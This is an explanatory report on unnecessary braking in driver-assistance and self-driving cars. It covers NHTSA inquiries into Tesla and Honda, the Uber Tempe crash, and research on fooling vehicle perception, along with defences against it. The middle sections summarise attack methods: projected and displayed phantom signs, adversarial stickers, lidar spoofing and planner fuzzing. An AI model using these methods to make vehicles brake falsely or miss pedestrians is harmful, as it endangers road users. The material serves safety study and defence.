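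Honda's cases involve AEB, and drivers have reported crashes. In April 2024 NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into Honda's CR-V and Accord to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. It had identified 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might relate to unnecessary emergency braking. The agency itself had received 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles* reported that the inquiry covered 2.99 million vehicles and that Honda knew of 1,991 reports that might be related.

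NHTSA upgraded a similar inquiry into Honda's Insight and Passport in January 2025. *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (NHTSA, 2025) lists 475 reports, three of which alleged a crash. Its summary mentions two reports of injury, but its table lists three incidents with eight people injured.

| Vehicles | System | Vehicles covered | Reports | Crashes reported | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
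| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | Cruise control | 695,000 | About 25,900 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | AEB | 2.99 million | 1,991 known to Honda; 1,294 complaints to NHTSA | 47 | Apparently still open |
| Honda Insight and Passport | AEB | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | Pending in December 2025 |

The CR-V and Accord inquiry appears to have led to neither a recall nor a closing decision. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025), on the consumer site CarComplaints, still listed the Insight and Passport inquiry as pending in December 2025, with no recall. No later decision appears to be public.

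In both inquiries, Honda answered that some customers might not have understood the system and its limitations. Many of the customers said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. Both accounts could be accurate. Any system that brakes at a low probability of a hazard will sometimes brake when there is none. The designers would expect this, so it would be normal in that sense, even if they had chosen the wrong threshold.

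A 2026 trial in California did little to settle that. More than 100,000 drivers had joined a class action over abrupt stops, and Honda's lawyer told the jury that the system was not "perfect" but was not defective by industry standards either (Varona, *Honda System Not 'Perfect,' But Also Not Defective, Jury Told*, 2026). The jury rejected the contract claims (Daily Journal, *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action*, 2026). On those claims, it decided whether Honda owed these buyers anything under their contracts, not how often the system brakes for nothing or how often that causes a crash.

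The complaint counts don't give those rates either. The Tesla inquiry has about 37 reports per 1,000 cars and the Insight and Passport inquiry about 1.6, but the Teslas did not necessarily brake falsely 23 times as often. The counts leave out how far people drove with each system switched on and how many false stops they never reported. Tesla supplied most of the reports about its cars. NHTSA also noted that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage.

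Drivers are probably more likely to report a false stop if it ends in a crash, so the Honda figures may overstate how often false stops cause crashes. The same tendency makes the absence of crashes in the Tesla reports more convincing. If the 25,900 reports were a random sample of such slowdowns, having no collisions among them would imply, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in 8,600 slowdowns leads to a collision. The reports are not a random sample, but drivers are unlikely to leave out a collision.

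The evidence therefore supports the premise only for partial slowdowns with a driver ready to press the accelerator, not for sudden emergency braking. No comparable set of reports covers cars without a driver. In about 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The agency did not report how many followed unnecessary braking.

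### Does a missed hazard do far more harm?

A missed hazard led to a death in Tempe, but none of the false stops in the Tesla or Honda inquiries is known to have killed anyone. Treating a missed hazard as 100 times as harmful as a false stop is an illustration, not a measurement, but hitting a pedestrian at 39 mph very likely does far more harm on average than a false stop.

Designers may still accept more misses if they expect a person to step in. Uber did so, relying on its operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. She was supposed to keep her foot above the brake pedal. NTSB investigators found that she had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the almost three minutes before the crash. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

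If the operator fails to respond in about a third of emergencies, the average harm from a miss falls only from 100 to about 34, and the braking threshold rises from about 1% to about 3%. Treating her as fully reliable would reduce that harm to zero, leaving the car no reason to brake. Looking down is only a rough measure of failing to respond, but it shows how much the threshold depends on what people do behind the wheel. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safeguards against it as a contributing factor.

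### Does braking more readily prevent collisions?

Volvo's simulations suggest that automatic emergency braking (AEB) could have prevented the Tempe collision. The company modelled how the test vehicle's factory-fitted AEB, which was off at the time, would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

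Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed. The timing is still a useful comparison. Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds later than the simulated AEB began to brake. It then withheld braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres.

A greater readiness to brake would have made little difference earlier, however, because Uber's software did not predict that the pedestrian would enter the car's path. It had been tracking her for more than four seconds before it detected the emergency. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and travelling at 44.8 mph. A comfortable stop would have taken about 48 metres by the formula of Vassilev and colleagues, assuming a dry road and one second to react. If the software had predicted her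 path correctly at that point, it could have waited another 1.3 seconds for confirmation and the car could still have stopped comfortably.

So the premise is true only for hazards that the system's earlier steps have recognised as such. For the others, the remedy is better detection and prediction, which can reduce misses without adding false stops.

### Do extra false stops leave the rest of the system unharmed?

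In the Uber case, a one-second delay meant to limit false alarms also slowed the system's reaction to real emergencies. According to the NTSB, during that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

The delay was also a crude remedy because it applied to every emergency, whether the evidence was a single odd reading or an object that several sensors had tracked for seconds. Several sensors had tracked the Tempe pedestrian for seconds, and although the software was unsure what she was, there was little doubt that something solid was in the road. A rule based on probability and the time left would have treated the two cases differently. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking system available during automated driving, which gave the vehicle a second chance to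 react.

Frequent false braking may also change how drivers behave. Tesla owners with an empty lane ahead were right to press the accelerator when their cars braked. But a driver who has done this many times might do it again when there is a real hazard he has not seen. NHTSA did not report any such case.

Complaints about false braking put pressure on manufacturers to reduce it, and they respond with software updates. Tesla released two in February and March 2022 that targeted unexpected slowing. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have helped, but NHTSA did not separate their effect from that of fading publicity. The agency also found that some patterns in Tesla's data matched the company's change in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

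In July 2026, Honda announced an update for 2018–2020 Accords and 2017–2019 CR-Vs. Honda's *Product Update* (2026), a bulletin for mechanics, first said that "unexpected vehicle deceleration may occur" because of software programming issues. A week later, Honda replaced this explanation and instead described changes to when the car slows down "or the extent of deceleration". It also extended the bulletin to cover cruise control as well as emergency braking. Changing the extent could mean slowing more gently when the evidence is weak, the compromise described earlier, but it could also mean braking less for real hazards. The bulletin does not give enough detail to tell.

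Neither company has published figures for both false braking and missed hazards from before and after its update. Tesla's false-braking reports could have fallen because its cars became better at telling shadows from obstacles, or because they became less likely to brake for anything. Only a test that also puts real hazards in front of the car can distinguish these explanations.

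## What tests with deliberately misleading inputs have found

Security researchers test for false braking directly by spoofing, which means deliberately giving a sensor or detector a misleading input. They present something that calls for no reaction and watch what the car does. Some tests run a detector by itself on recorded data, some use a simulator or a small research vehicle, and only a few use a production car. Even then, researchers sometimes record only what the dashboard displays, not whether the car brakes.

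### Three kinds of spoofing

A phantom is a plain image of an object that someone projects, displays or prints to make a driving system react. The photograph of a child on the blowing paper would be a phantom if someone had released it in front of the car on purpose. The attacker doesn't need to know how the detector works, because an ordinary picture of a person can be enough. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues put the cost of the equipment at a few hundred dollars. Ordinary pictures can also deceive a car by accident, as the Burger King sign that stopped a Tesla did.

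An adversarial example is a pattern that a program computes to fool a particular model. The program makes many small changes to an image and keeps those that push the model towards a wrong answer. To a person, an altered stop sign may look like an easily readable sign with colourful stickers on it. The attacker needs access to the model, or to a substitute similar enough that the pattern works on both. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), researchers without access to a commercial car's sign reader printed altered signs that consistently fooled it in real driving conditions. Such patterns are very unlikely to appear on a road by chance.

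The third kind of spoofing sends false signals to a sensor. An attacker can aim laser pulses at a lidar so that it records points where there is nothing, or loses the points that belong to a real object. The data are already wrong when they reach the detector, so the attacker needs to know how the sensor works but not how the detector does. Lidars on nearby cars can also interfere with each other by accident.

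Much of the research on adversarial examples is only loosely connected to driving. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, reviewed 237 papers on attacks and defences and classed only 79 as specific to autonomous systems. Some attacks are purely digital and alter the image data after the camera has captured it, which requires access to the car's computers.

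### Projected and displayed phantoms

The best-known phantom experiments used a production Tesla Model X with two versions of the company's driving computer, 2.5 and 3, so the results apply to hardware from about 2020. In one experiment, Nassi and colleagues projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove towards it with the cruise control set to 18 mph. The car treated the image as a real obstacle and braked by itself to 14 mph. This single slowdown doesn't establish how often the car would react, or how hard it would brake at a higher speed.

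A second experiment measured how long a phantom stop sign had to be visible for the car to detect it. The researchers projected 24 videos, at 24 frames a second, onto a white screen two metres in front of the car. The sign appeared for one frame at a time (about 41 milliseconds) in the first video, two frames in the second, and so on up to a full second. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames.

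These longer signs appeared 105 times in the videos. If the researchers played each video once, the true detection rate was probably above 97% for that car and that screen. The experiment did not test braking.

A car could reject brief phantoms by waiting to see whether a sign persists, but it would then react later to real signs and people.

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, in *Demo* (2021), hid a stop sign in a McDonald's video advertisement from YouTube. They added the sign to the upper left corner of nine consecutive frames, lasting 500 milliseconds in all, and played the video on a 42-inch television on a campus road. A Tesla approached with Autopilot engaged and stopped in the middle of the road. The car might have stopped for the television, which was a solid object standing in the road. The best evidence that the sign caused the stop is that Autopilot identified the sign immediately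 before stopping.

The car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected a solid pedestrian where the projection was. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla had programmed a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car relied on the camera when the other sensors' readings conflicted with it. They inferred this from the car's behaviour, without access to its software.

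The decision rule described earlier supports such a policy for pedestrians, since an empty radar reading is weak evidence that nobody is there. Depth measurements would have helped little with a stop sign, because a real sign is also flat. The researchers proposed GhostBusters, a check that uses only camera images to tell phantoms from real objects.

### Printed phantoms

A printed phantom needs no projector or screen, and an attacker who alters an advertisement before printing never has to go near the road. In the 2022 experiment with the lottery advertisement, Nassi and colleagues drove a Renault Captur behind the car carrying the poster, in a closed car park. The Mobileye device that misread the poster can only alert the driver, so the experiment could not test braking. A car that set its own speed from signs might slow down for the false 30 km/h limit or speed up for the false 50 km/h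 limit. Speeding up could be the more dangerous mistake if the street's real limit were lower.

Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, studied distorted pictures of cars lying flat on the road. Like some pavement art, such a picture looks like a solid, upright object from one viewpoint and like a long smear from others. Its apparent height depends on how far away the camera is:

apparent height = (camera height × length of picture) / (distance to picture + length of picture)

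For example, if a picture covers 8 metres of road and the camera is 1.4 metres above the ground, the picture appears to stand 0.7 metres tall from 8 metres away. From 20 metres away, it appears only 0.4 metres tall and no longer has the proportions of a car.

Shuvo and Hossain placed their pictures in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested four detectors at speeds of 20 to 50 mph. The illusion began to work within about 10 metres of the car. In their test at different speeds, it succeeded in every frame by the time the car was 7 metres away. Over the range from 3 to 9 metres, it achieved 71% of the highest possible score in sunshine and 56% in rain. The weakest result was 27%, for the detector RetinaNet. The researchers had chosen the picture's dimensions by searching for those that best fooled a fifth detector, so their phantom was partly an adversarial example.

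The experiment used no real car, and its success rate counted false detections, not brake commands. Shuvo and Hossain argue that an obstacle appearing so late would force a car to brake hard and risk a collision from behind. But the short range limits how much the car can slow down. If a car at 30 mph first detects the picture 8 metres away, takes 0.4 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², it loses only about 3 mph before it reaches the picture. The danger therefore depends on whether the car releases the brakes once the picture disappears under the bonnet, which a test of detectors cannot show.

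### False lidar signals

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) lists eight earlier studies of lidar spoofing, none of which covered more than 15 metres or a closing speed above 5 km/h. In the researchers' own experiment, on a private road, a car with a roof-mounted lidar drove at 10 to 60 km/h towards a person standing two metres outside the lane, while a roadside device sent laser pulses at the lidar from up to 110 metres away. They made four runs at each speed.

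The researchers first used spoofing to try to remove a person from the data of a Livox Horizon lidar. At 60 km/h, the detector missed the person in at least 96% of measurements until the car was 20 metres away, which is about the braking distance at that speed. Without spoofing, it found the person every time between 10 and 40 metres. Higher speeds did not make the spoofing less effective.

Some newer lidars use pulse fingerprinting, which helps them recognise their own reflections. Manufacturers introduced it to prevent interference between lidars. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, reports that fingerprinting and randomised timing also make some older attacks harder. Sato and colleagues adapted their method to the Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting, and reported that it succeeded in every measurement at 60 km/h when the car was more than 40 metres from the person.

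Their results at closer range are much weaker than they may appear. Between 20 and 30 metres, the reported success rate at 60 km/h was 50%, but the detector missed the person in 51% of measurements even without spoofing. If "success" means only that the detector missed the person, the attack made no measurable difference at that distance. The attack clearly made a difference between 40 and 50 metres, because the detector missed the person in only 30% of measurements there without spoofing.

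These fast runs tested a lidar and a detector, but no driving software controlled the car. To test a complete system, Sato and colleagues used a small research vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock SUV without spoofing, but when the lidar was spoofed, it failed to detect the SUV and drove into it at up to 5 km/h. In another run, at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that existed only in the lidar data and stayed there until the spoofing ended.

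The brakes responded to a false obstacle, but the test used a research vehicle that found obstacles by grouping lidar points. Creating the false wall also required an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern. Newer lidars randomise their timing, which defeats that method.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes a way to recover the scene when false pulses swamp a lidar, and cites earlier evidence that existing countermeasures could still leave pedestrians undetected. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues used false lidar points to corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position. They could detect the attack by comparing the movement estimated from the lidar with the movement measured by the vehicle's motion sensors.

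In *ATLAS*, the most recent large comparison, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on altered recordings, without a car or brakes. They took lidar data from 195 drives in Waymo's public collection and simulated attacks that added false vehicles or removed real ones. In the hardest test with a false vehicle at a fixed place on the road, the detectors accepted it as real 32% to 54% of the time.

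Detectors that scored better on ordinary data were generally easier to fool with false vehicles, though they coped better with missing points. One detector accepted 54% of the false vehicles, yet its score on the standard accuracy measure fell only from 74.4 on clean data to 74.1 under attack, so a developer who looked only at that measure would hardly notice the problem. For most of the detectors, at least a fifth of the false detections had confidence scores above 0.7, so raising the threshold slightly would not remove them. Another detector also used camera images, which did not show the false vehicles, but it still accepted 37% of them.

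Zhang, Panse and colleagues blame a common training method. To give a detector more examples, developers copy vehicles from one lidar recording and paste them into another, often without removing the points that the pasted vehicles would block. The detector may therefore learn to accept data that no real object could produce. The evidence for this is indirect. When the researchers gave one detector a memory of the scene, it coped slightly better with missing points but became somewhat more likely to accept false vehicles, so a lack of memory did not seem to be the cause.

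### Harmless objects that stop the planning software

A car can also stop unnecessarily when its perception is correct. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), by researchers at the University of California, Irvine, examines planning software, the part of a driving system that decides when to cruise, change lanes or stop. It describes PlanFuzz, a tool that searches for situations in which ordinary roadside objects make the planner too cautious. PlanFuzz found nine flaws in three planners from the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware. In the university's account of the study, Bell reports that roadside cardboard boxes and bicycles made vehicles stop permanently on empty roads and at intersections.

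One cause was a fixed safety margin. Ziwen Wan, the study's lead author, explained in Urgent Communications' *Research claims driverless tech still too easy to trick* that Apollo required the same clearance on either side of the vehicle at any speed. Suppose a car 2 metres wide is in the middle of a lane 2.8 metres wide, and a box sits just outside the line, 0.4 metres from the car's side. If the planner requires 0.5 metres, the car stops and stays stopped for as long as the box is there. A human driver would creep past, and Wan suggested that a margin that varied with speed would have let the software do the same.

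The box is real and the software locates it correctly, so a better detector would not solve this problem. Adding lidar or radar would only confirm the box's position. The box is a look-alike because it stands outside the vehicle's path, and the planner's rule does not account for that difference. The planner also responds the same way whether someone left the box there on purpose or it fell off a lorry.

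The researchers used simulations and data recorded by real vehicles to show that the software would decide to stop. They did not test a production car or its brakes.

### Tests on newer production cars

The broadest recent test of cars on sale used stickers on traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They chose the four from the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but did not reveal which ones. They drove each car at 5 mph towards stop signs or signs showing a 25 mph speed limit, on the roof of a car park in afternoon sunshine. The signs carried adversarial patterns from three earlier studies, all designed to make signs undetectable.

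Researchers tried 30 combinations of car, sign and misleading pattern, three times each. In 28 combinations, the car displayed the correct sign every time. In the other two, both involving stop signs and the same car, it never did. In the original studies, the patterns had succeeded 51.6% of the time on average against models they were not designed for. The researchers measured what the car displayed to the driver, not whether it braked.

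Part of the explanation may be that the cars store the signs they detect. In a separate test, the researchers showed each parked car an ordinary sign for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. This is useful when a lorry blocks the view of a real sign, but it also means that an attack that hides a sign must work every time the car could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once.

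If an attack has a probability p of fooling the car at each of n independent opportunities, then

chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five opportunities, it hides a sign about 3% of the time, because it must work all five times, and creates a false one about 97% of the time, because it needs to work only once. Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to attacks from one earlier study, using six research models as targets, and estimated success rates of 12% for hiding a sign and 64% for creating one. They did not test false signs on the four cars.

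UC Irvine (2025) quotes the lead author, Ningfei Wang, as saying that this memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected." The university's announcement also lists unintended emergency braking as a possible consequence of such attacks, but the tests on the four cars provide no evidence about braking. If a car acts on signs stored in its memory, a phantom that lasts half a second could affect it for much longer.

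### How far the results apply to cars on the road

Of all these experiments, only the two with the Tesla and projected or displayed images made a production car brake.

| Misleading input | What the researchers tested | Did the brakes respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Projected pedestrian (Nassi and colleagues) | Production car, hardware of about 2020 | Yes, from 18 to 14 mph |
| Stop sign in a video advertisement (Nassi and colleagues) | Production car, hardware of about 2020 | Yes, to a stop |
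| Speed limits in a printed advertisement (Nassi and colleagues) | Warning device in a car | The device cannot brake |
| Distorted road picture (Shuvo and Hossain) | Detectors in a simulator | Not measured |
| False lidar wall (Sato and colleagues) | Research vehicle | Yes, to a stop |
| False vehicles in lidar recordings (Zhang, Panse and colleagues) | Detectors alone | Not measured |
| Real boxes and bicycles (*Too Afraid to Drive*) | Planning software | The software decided to stop |
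| Stickers on signs (Wang and colleagues) | Four production cars, 2023–2024 | Not measured |

Since the Tesla tests, the company has stopped using radar and changed its software many times, so a current Model X may not react the same way. No public test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated either experiment on a current production car. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, projected false lane lines in front of small research cars and made them steer off course. But these cars had a single camera, no defences and a top speed of about 2 metres per second, so the result is weak evidence of how a family car would react.

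The lidar detectors in *ATLAS* show that newer software is not necessarily harder to fool. The age of the Tesla experiments is a reason to repeat them, but it is not evidence that manufacturers have solved the problem.

The closed roads and low speeds may also limit what these tests show, although researchers have good reason to use them, since projecting a pedestrian into live traffic could cause a collision. Higher speeds could make a phantom more or less effective. By the stopping-distance formula used earlier, a car on a dry road that takes one second to react and then brakes hard needs about 12.5 metres to stop from 18 mph and 99 metres from 70 mph. A phantom would have to be about eight times as large to look the same size from the greater distance, and a projection would probably be harder to see. But a faster car also has less time to check what it has seen. The lidar experiment found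 no loss of effect up to 60 km/h, but it tested whether the laser could stay on target, not how a driving system would judge the evidence.

One car that stops for an advertisement is enough to prove that this can happen, but tests on so few vehicles cannot show how many car models would do the same. The sticker tests show how risky it is to guess. One pattern that had reportedly worked on an earlier commercial car had no effect on any of the four that Wang and colleagues tested. Another had worked in less than 20% of attempts against other research models, yet it fooled one of the production cars every time.

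Results for a detector alone are therefore a poor guide to how a whole car will behave. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attack made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system. Tracking and planning can correct a detector's mistake, but they can also make an unnecessary stop more likely, as with the remembered signs and the fixed safety margin.

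The risk to everyday safety depends on the kind of input. Computed patterns and aimed lasers are dangerous only if someone chooses to use them, and the experiments cannot show how likely that is. Pictures of people on buses, numbers on posters and boxes beside narrow lanes are already on the roads, and a car that reacts to them will brake unnecessarily even without an attacker.

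## What evidence shows that an object is really there

An ordinary picture can fool a detector, so the car needs evidence beyond appearance. It can measure the object's distance, size and motion, and check whether such an object belongs in that place. Each cue fails in some conditions, so the car has to compare several.

### Measuring distance with cameras

A stereo pair is two cameras a known distance apart. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same position. The size of this shift gives the distance:

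distance = (focal length × camera spacing) / shift

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 30 centimetres apart. An object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the two images, and one 68 metres away shifts by 4.4 pixels. If the software misjudges the shift by half a pixel, its distance estimate is wrong by about 17 centimetres for the near object and about 8 metres for the far one. The software also has to find the same point in both images, which is difficult on a blank wall, along a row of identical railings, in the dark or in sun glare.

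A single camera can also estimate distance as the car moves, because nearby objects shift across the image faster than distant ones. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Miller describes two Mercedes cars that the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns equipped in the 1990s to drive themselves using this method. They needed several frames to work out a distance, which was dangerous when another car suddenly cut in. The method also gives wrong distances for moving objects unless the software can separate their movement from the car's.

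A change of view can also reveal that a picture is flat. As the car moves, a real person shifts against the background, while everything in a poster shifts together as one surface. This should catch the distorted road pictures that Shuvo and Hossain tested, but they estimated that a car going 30 to 40 mph would have only 0.4 to 0.6 seconds left to react.

The third camera cue is the growth of the image. An object's image gets bigger as the car approaches, and the rate of growth gives the time to contact:

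time to contact = image size / rate of growth of the image

The software needs only one camera and doesn't need to know the object's real size or distance. The formula assumes that the closing speed is steady and that the object keeps its shape. It works poorly for distant objects because their images may grow by less than a pixel between frames, and a detector's boxes can easily vary by more than that.

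### What lidar and radar add

Lidar measures distance directly in many directions, so it records shape. In lidar data, an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road appears as flat road, and a face on the side of a bus appears as part of a flat panel. Shape becomes less clear with distance because fewer pulses land on the object.

A mirror can make lidar record an object that isn't there, without any electronics. A pulse may bounce off the mirror, hit something else and return by the same route, so the lidar places that object behind the mirror. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes a test of this effect using mirrored boards and the Autoware driving system. One detector labelled the false object a car in all three recordings made with the largest board (0.60 square metres). The highest score it gave the false object was 0.705, about the median for the real objects it found. It made this mistake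 in only 13 of the 216 scans with a false object, which included scans with two smaller boards.

A filter that removes such points eliminated the mistake, but the detector then missed 21 of the 3,296 real objects (about 0.6%) that it had found without the filter.

Radar is most useful when it detects something, because it measures the closing speed directly. A reading that matches a walking person's speed supports the camera's classification of the object as a pedestrian. The absence of a radar detection is much weaker evidence. A strong reflection doesn't prove that the object is dangerous, since a small piece of metal can produce one. Attackers can also falsify radar readings. Halfacree reports in *MadRadar Triggers "Hallucinations" in Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems, Researchers Say* that engineers at Duke University made a false vehicle appear and a real one disappear without knowing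 much about the radar they were attacking.

### The sheet of paper, worked through

Suppose the blowing sheet has a 25-centimetre figure printed on it and is 10 metres from the camera. The figure looks as tall as a 1.7-metre person 68 metres away. The car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and a light breeze is blowing the sheet towards it, so the gap closes at 15 m/s, about the same speed as if a real person were walking briskly towards the car.

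| | Printed figure | Real person |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 25 cm | 1.7 m |
| Distance | 10 m | 68 m |
| Height in the image (focal length 1,000 pixels) | 25 pixels | 25 pixels |
| Growth in the next 0.05 seconds | 2 pixels | 0.3 pixels |
| Time to contact | 0.67 seconds | 4.5 seconds |

The software cannot tell the two apart from a single image, but two images may be enough. If it assumes that the figure is a person of normal height, it puts her 68 metres away. If her image is growing at a rate that implies contact in 0.67 seconds, the gap would have to be closing at about 100 m/s. The car accounts for only 13.4 m/s of this, so she would have to be running towards it at nearly 200 mph.

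Stereo or lidar gives a more direct answer, but it is easy to misread. Either would report something 10 metres ahead, and that is correct. The paper is a real object with a real distance, so finding depth doesn't clear it up. A car that braked for everything with a solid lidar return would brake for the paper, and brake hard, because contact is so close. The distance is useful because it gives the size:

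real height = image height × distance / focal length

The useful check is whether an object's size, distance, movement and class agree. For example, an object classed as a "person" that is 25 pixels tall at 10 metres is only 25 centimetres tall, which is too short for anyone standing there. A child 1.1 metres tall would take up 110 pixels at that distance.

Checking whether the figure's feet are on the ground may not help. If the camera is 1.4 metres above a level road and the bottom of the figure is about 1.2 metres above the road, its feet line up with the spot where a person 68 metres away would stand. They stay lined up as the car approaches, as long as the sheet stays at that height.

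Wind interferes with the growth cue. In a tenth of a second the sheet comes 1.5 metres closer, which should make the figure about 18% taller in the image. If the sheet tips back by 32 degrees in that time, the tilt cancels the growth. A 25 mph gust that carried the sheet along ahead of the car would reduce the closing speed to about 2.2 m/s, and the image would grow just as a real person's would at 68 metres. Over more frames, a tumbling sheet will usually change size and shape erratically, but waiting for them takes time, and people also change shape when they bend down or open an umbrella.

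A rule that treats flat objects as pictures would fail to recognise a picture on a crumpled sheet, because the sheet is no longer flat. Crumpling also distorts the figure, which may lower the detector's score.

Neither wind nor folding can make an A4 sheet longer than about 36 centimetres from corner to corner, so its measured size still distinguishes it from a whole person standing at the same distance. But a small measurement doesn't rule out a person who is partly hidden. The visible head and shoulders of a child behind a parked car's bonnet might be only 25 centimetres tall, and ignoring the child would be a worse mistake than braking for paper. Before the software uses size to rule out a person, it has to establish that nothing is hiding the rest of the body. The check also fails for a life-size poster of a person, which is the right height at every distance.

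### Movement and context

Movement over a longer period can show whether an object behaves like the class the detector gave it. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues built PercepGuard to detect attacks that make a detector misclassify a real object. In one such attack, a screen on the back of a car makes the vehicle behind classify that car as a person. A tracker supplies the position, height and width of the object's box in each frame. A second model predicts the class from these boxes alone, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's class.

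On recorded driving data, PercepGuard caught up to 99% of attacks and raised false alarms for at most 5% of genuine objects. Detection fell to 85.6% when attackers who knew about the check also manipulated the shape of the boxes. It returned to 99% in simulation after the researchers gave the model the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. Speed helps expose these attacks because, for example, a person cannot keep pace with a car at 50 mph, whatever the shape of the box. In physical tests with a screen or projector on a moving vehicle, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks.

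A false alarm rate of 5% is too high if the car ignores every object that fails the check, because it would ignore up to one real object in 20. It is safer for the car to consult other sensors when an object fails. The check can also miss small errors. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that slightly shifts an object's box without changing its class. The track still looks normal for a car, but the software predicts the wrong path.

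Context is evidence about whether an object belongs where it appears. The 2019 survey *Vulnerable road user detection* suggests discarding "pedestrians" who are not on the ground, and notes that tracking helps with reflections because they may disappear in the next frame. Context is good evidence about traffic signs, whose authority depends partly on where they stand, but weaker evidence about objects in the road, since many hazards are dangerous because they are out of place. A car must brake for a child on a motorway, for example, even though a child is as unlikely there as a stop sign.

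*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes software that reasons about both movement and context. It used the language model GPT-4 to review a driving system's detections. When a stop sign turned into a speed limit sign within a short distance, GPT-4's output labeled the scene implausible. One of the two readings had to be wrong, and the output recommended preparing to stop because it was safer to assume that the first was correct.

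### GhostBusters

GhostBusters, the camera-based check that Nassi and colleagues proposed after their phantom experiments, uses four small neural networks to examine each road sign a detector finds. The context network receives the surroundings with the sign masked out and estimates whether a sign belongs there. The surface network receives the sign in colour and can pick up bricks or leaves showing through a projection. The light network receives only brightness, because a projected sign gives off more light than a real one normally reflects. The depth network receives the movement of each part of the image between frames, which carries information about distance. A fifth network combines the four outputs to determine whether the sign is real.

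The committee detected 99.4% of phantoms at a threshold where it rejected no real signs in the test. A single network trained on the same signs detected 97.6%. GhostBusters reduced the success rate of phantoms against seven sign detectors from 81.2–99.7% to 0.01%. The check takes about 1.2 milliseconds per sign, so it would hardly delay braking.

These numbers are less precise than they look. The test set contained 5,108 images, so 0.01% is about half an image. The researchers also describe the remaining success rate more loosely, as under 1% on average. If half the test images showed real signs, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about one in 850 even with no false positives among them. The uncertainty is larger if many of the images are neighbouring frames of the same sign.

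The result probably does not carry over to unseen kinds of look-alike. The researchers filmed real signs on city streets at night and phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. They trained the networks on 80% of the images and tested them on the rest, so the test phantoms were the same kind as the training ones. A printed sign on a poster reflects daylight as a real sign does, which removes the light cue. The poster may be as smooth as sheet metal, and both are flat, so surface and depth would be of little help in telling them apart. The committee would have to rely mostly on context. A printed child would in principle be easier for the depth network to identify as fake, since real children are not flat, but the researchers trained the committee only on signs.

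The researchers recommend finding the edge cases missing from the training data and retraining on them. Retraining helps only with look-alikes someone has thought of. A harder test would be to train the committee on eight surfaces and test it on the ninth, or to train it on projections and test it on posters.

### Later consistency checks

*UNCOVER* (2024) describes a filter that measures how depth changes inside each detection box. Depth changes abruptly at the edges of a solid object but gradually across a marking on the road. The filter mostly affects nearby objects, because depth estimates get worse farther from the camera. It would remove the detection of a child painted on the road, but not of a child pictured on a blowing sheet, because the sheet has edges like any other object.

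*FuzzRisk* (2024) finds objects in a depth map separately from the detector, then compares the two sets of objects by how much their boxes overlap and how closely their distances match. If the detector puts a person 68 metres away and the depth map has an edge 10 metres away in the same direction, the method treats the mismatch as a sign of risk. It uses such mismatches to estimate the risk of a collision without deciding what the object is.

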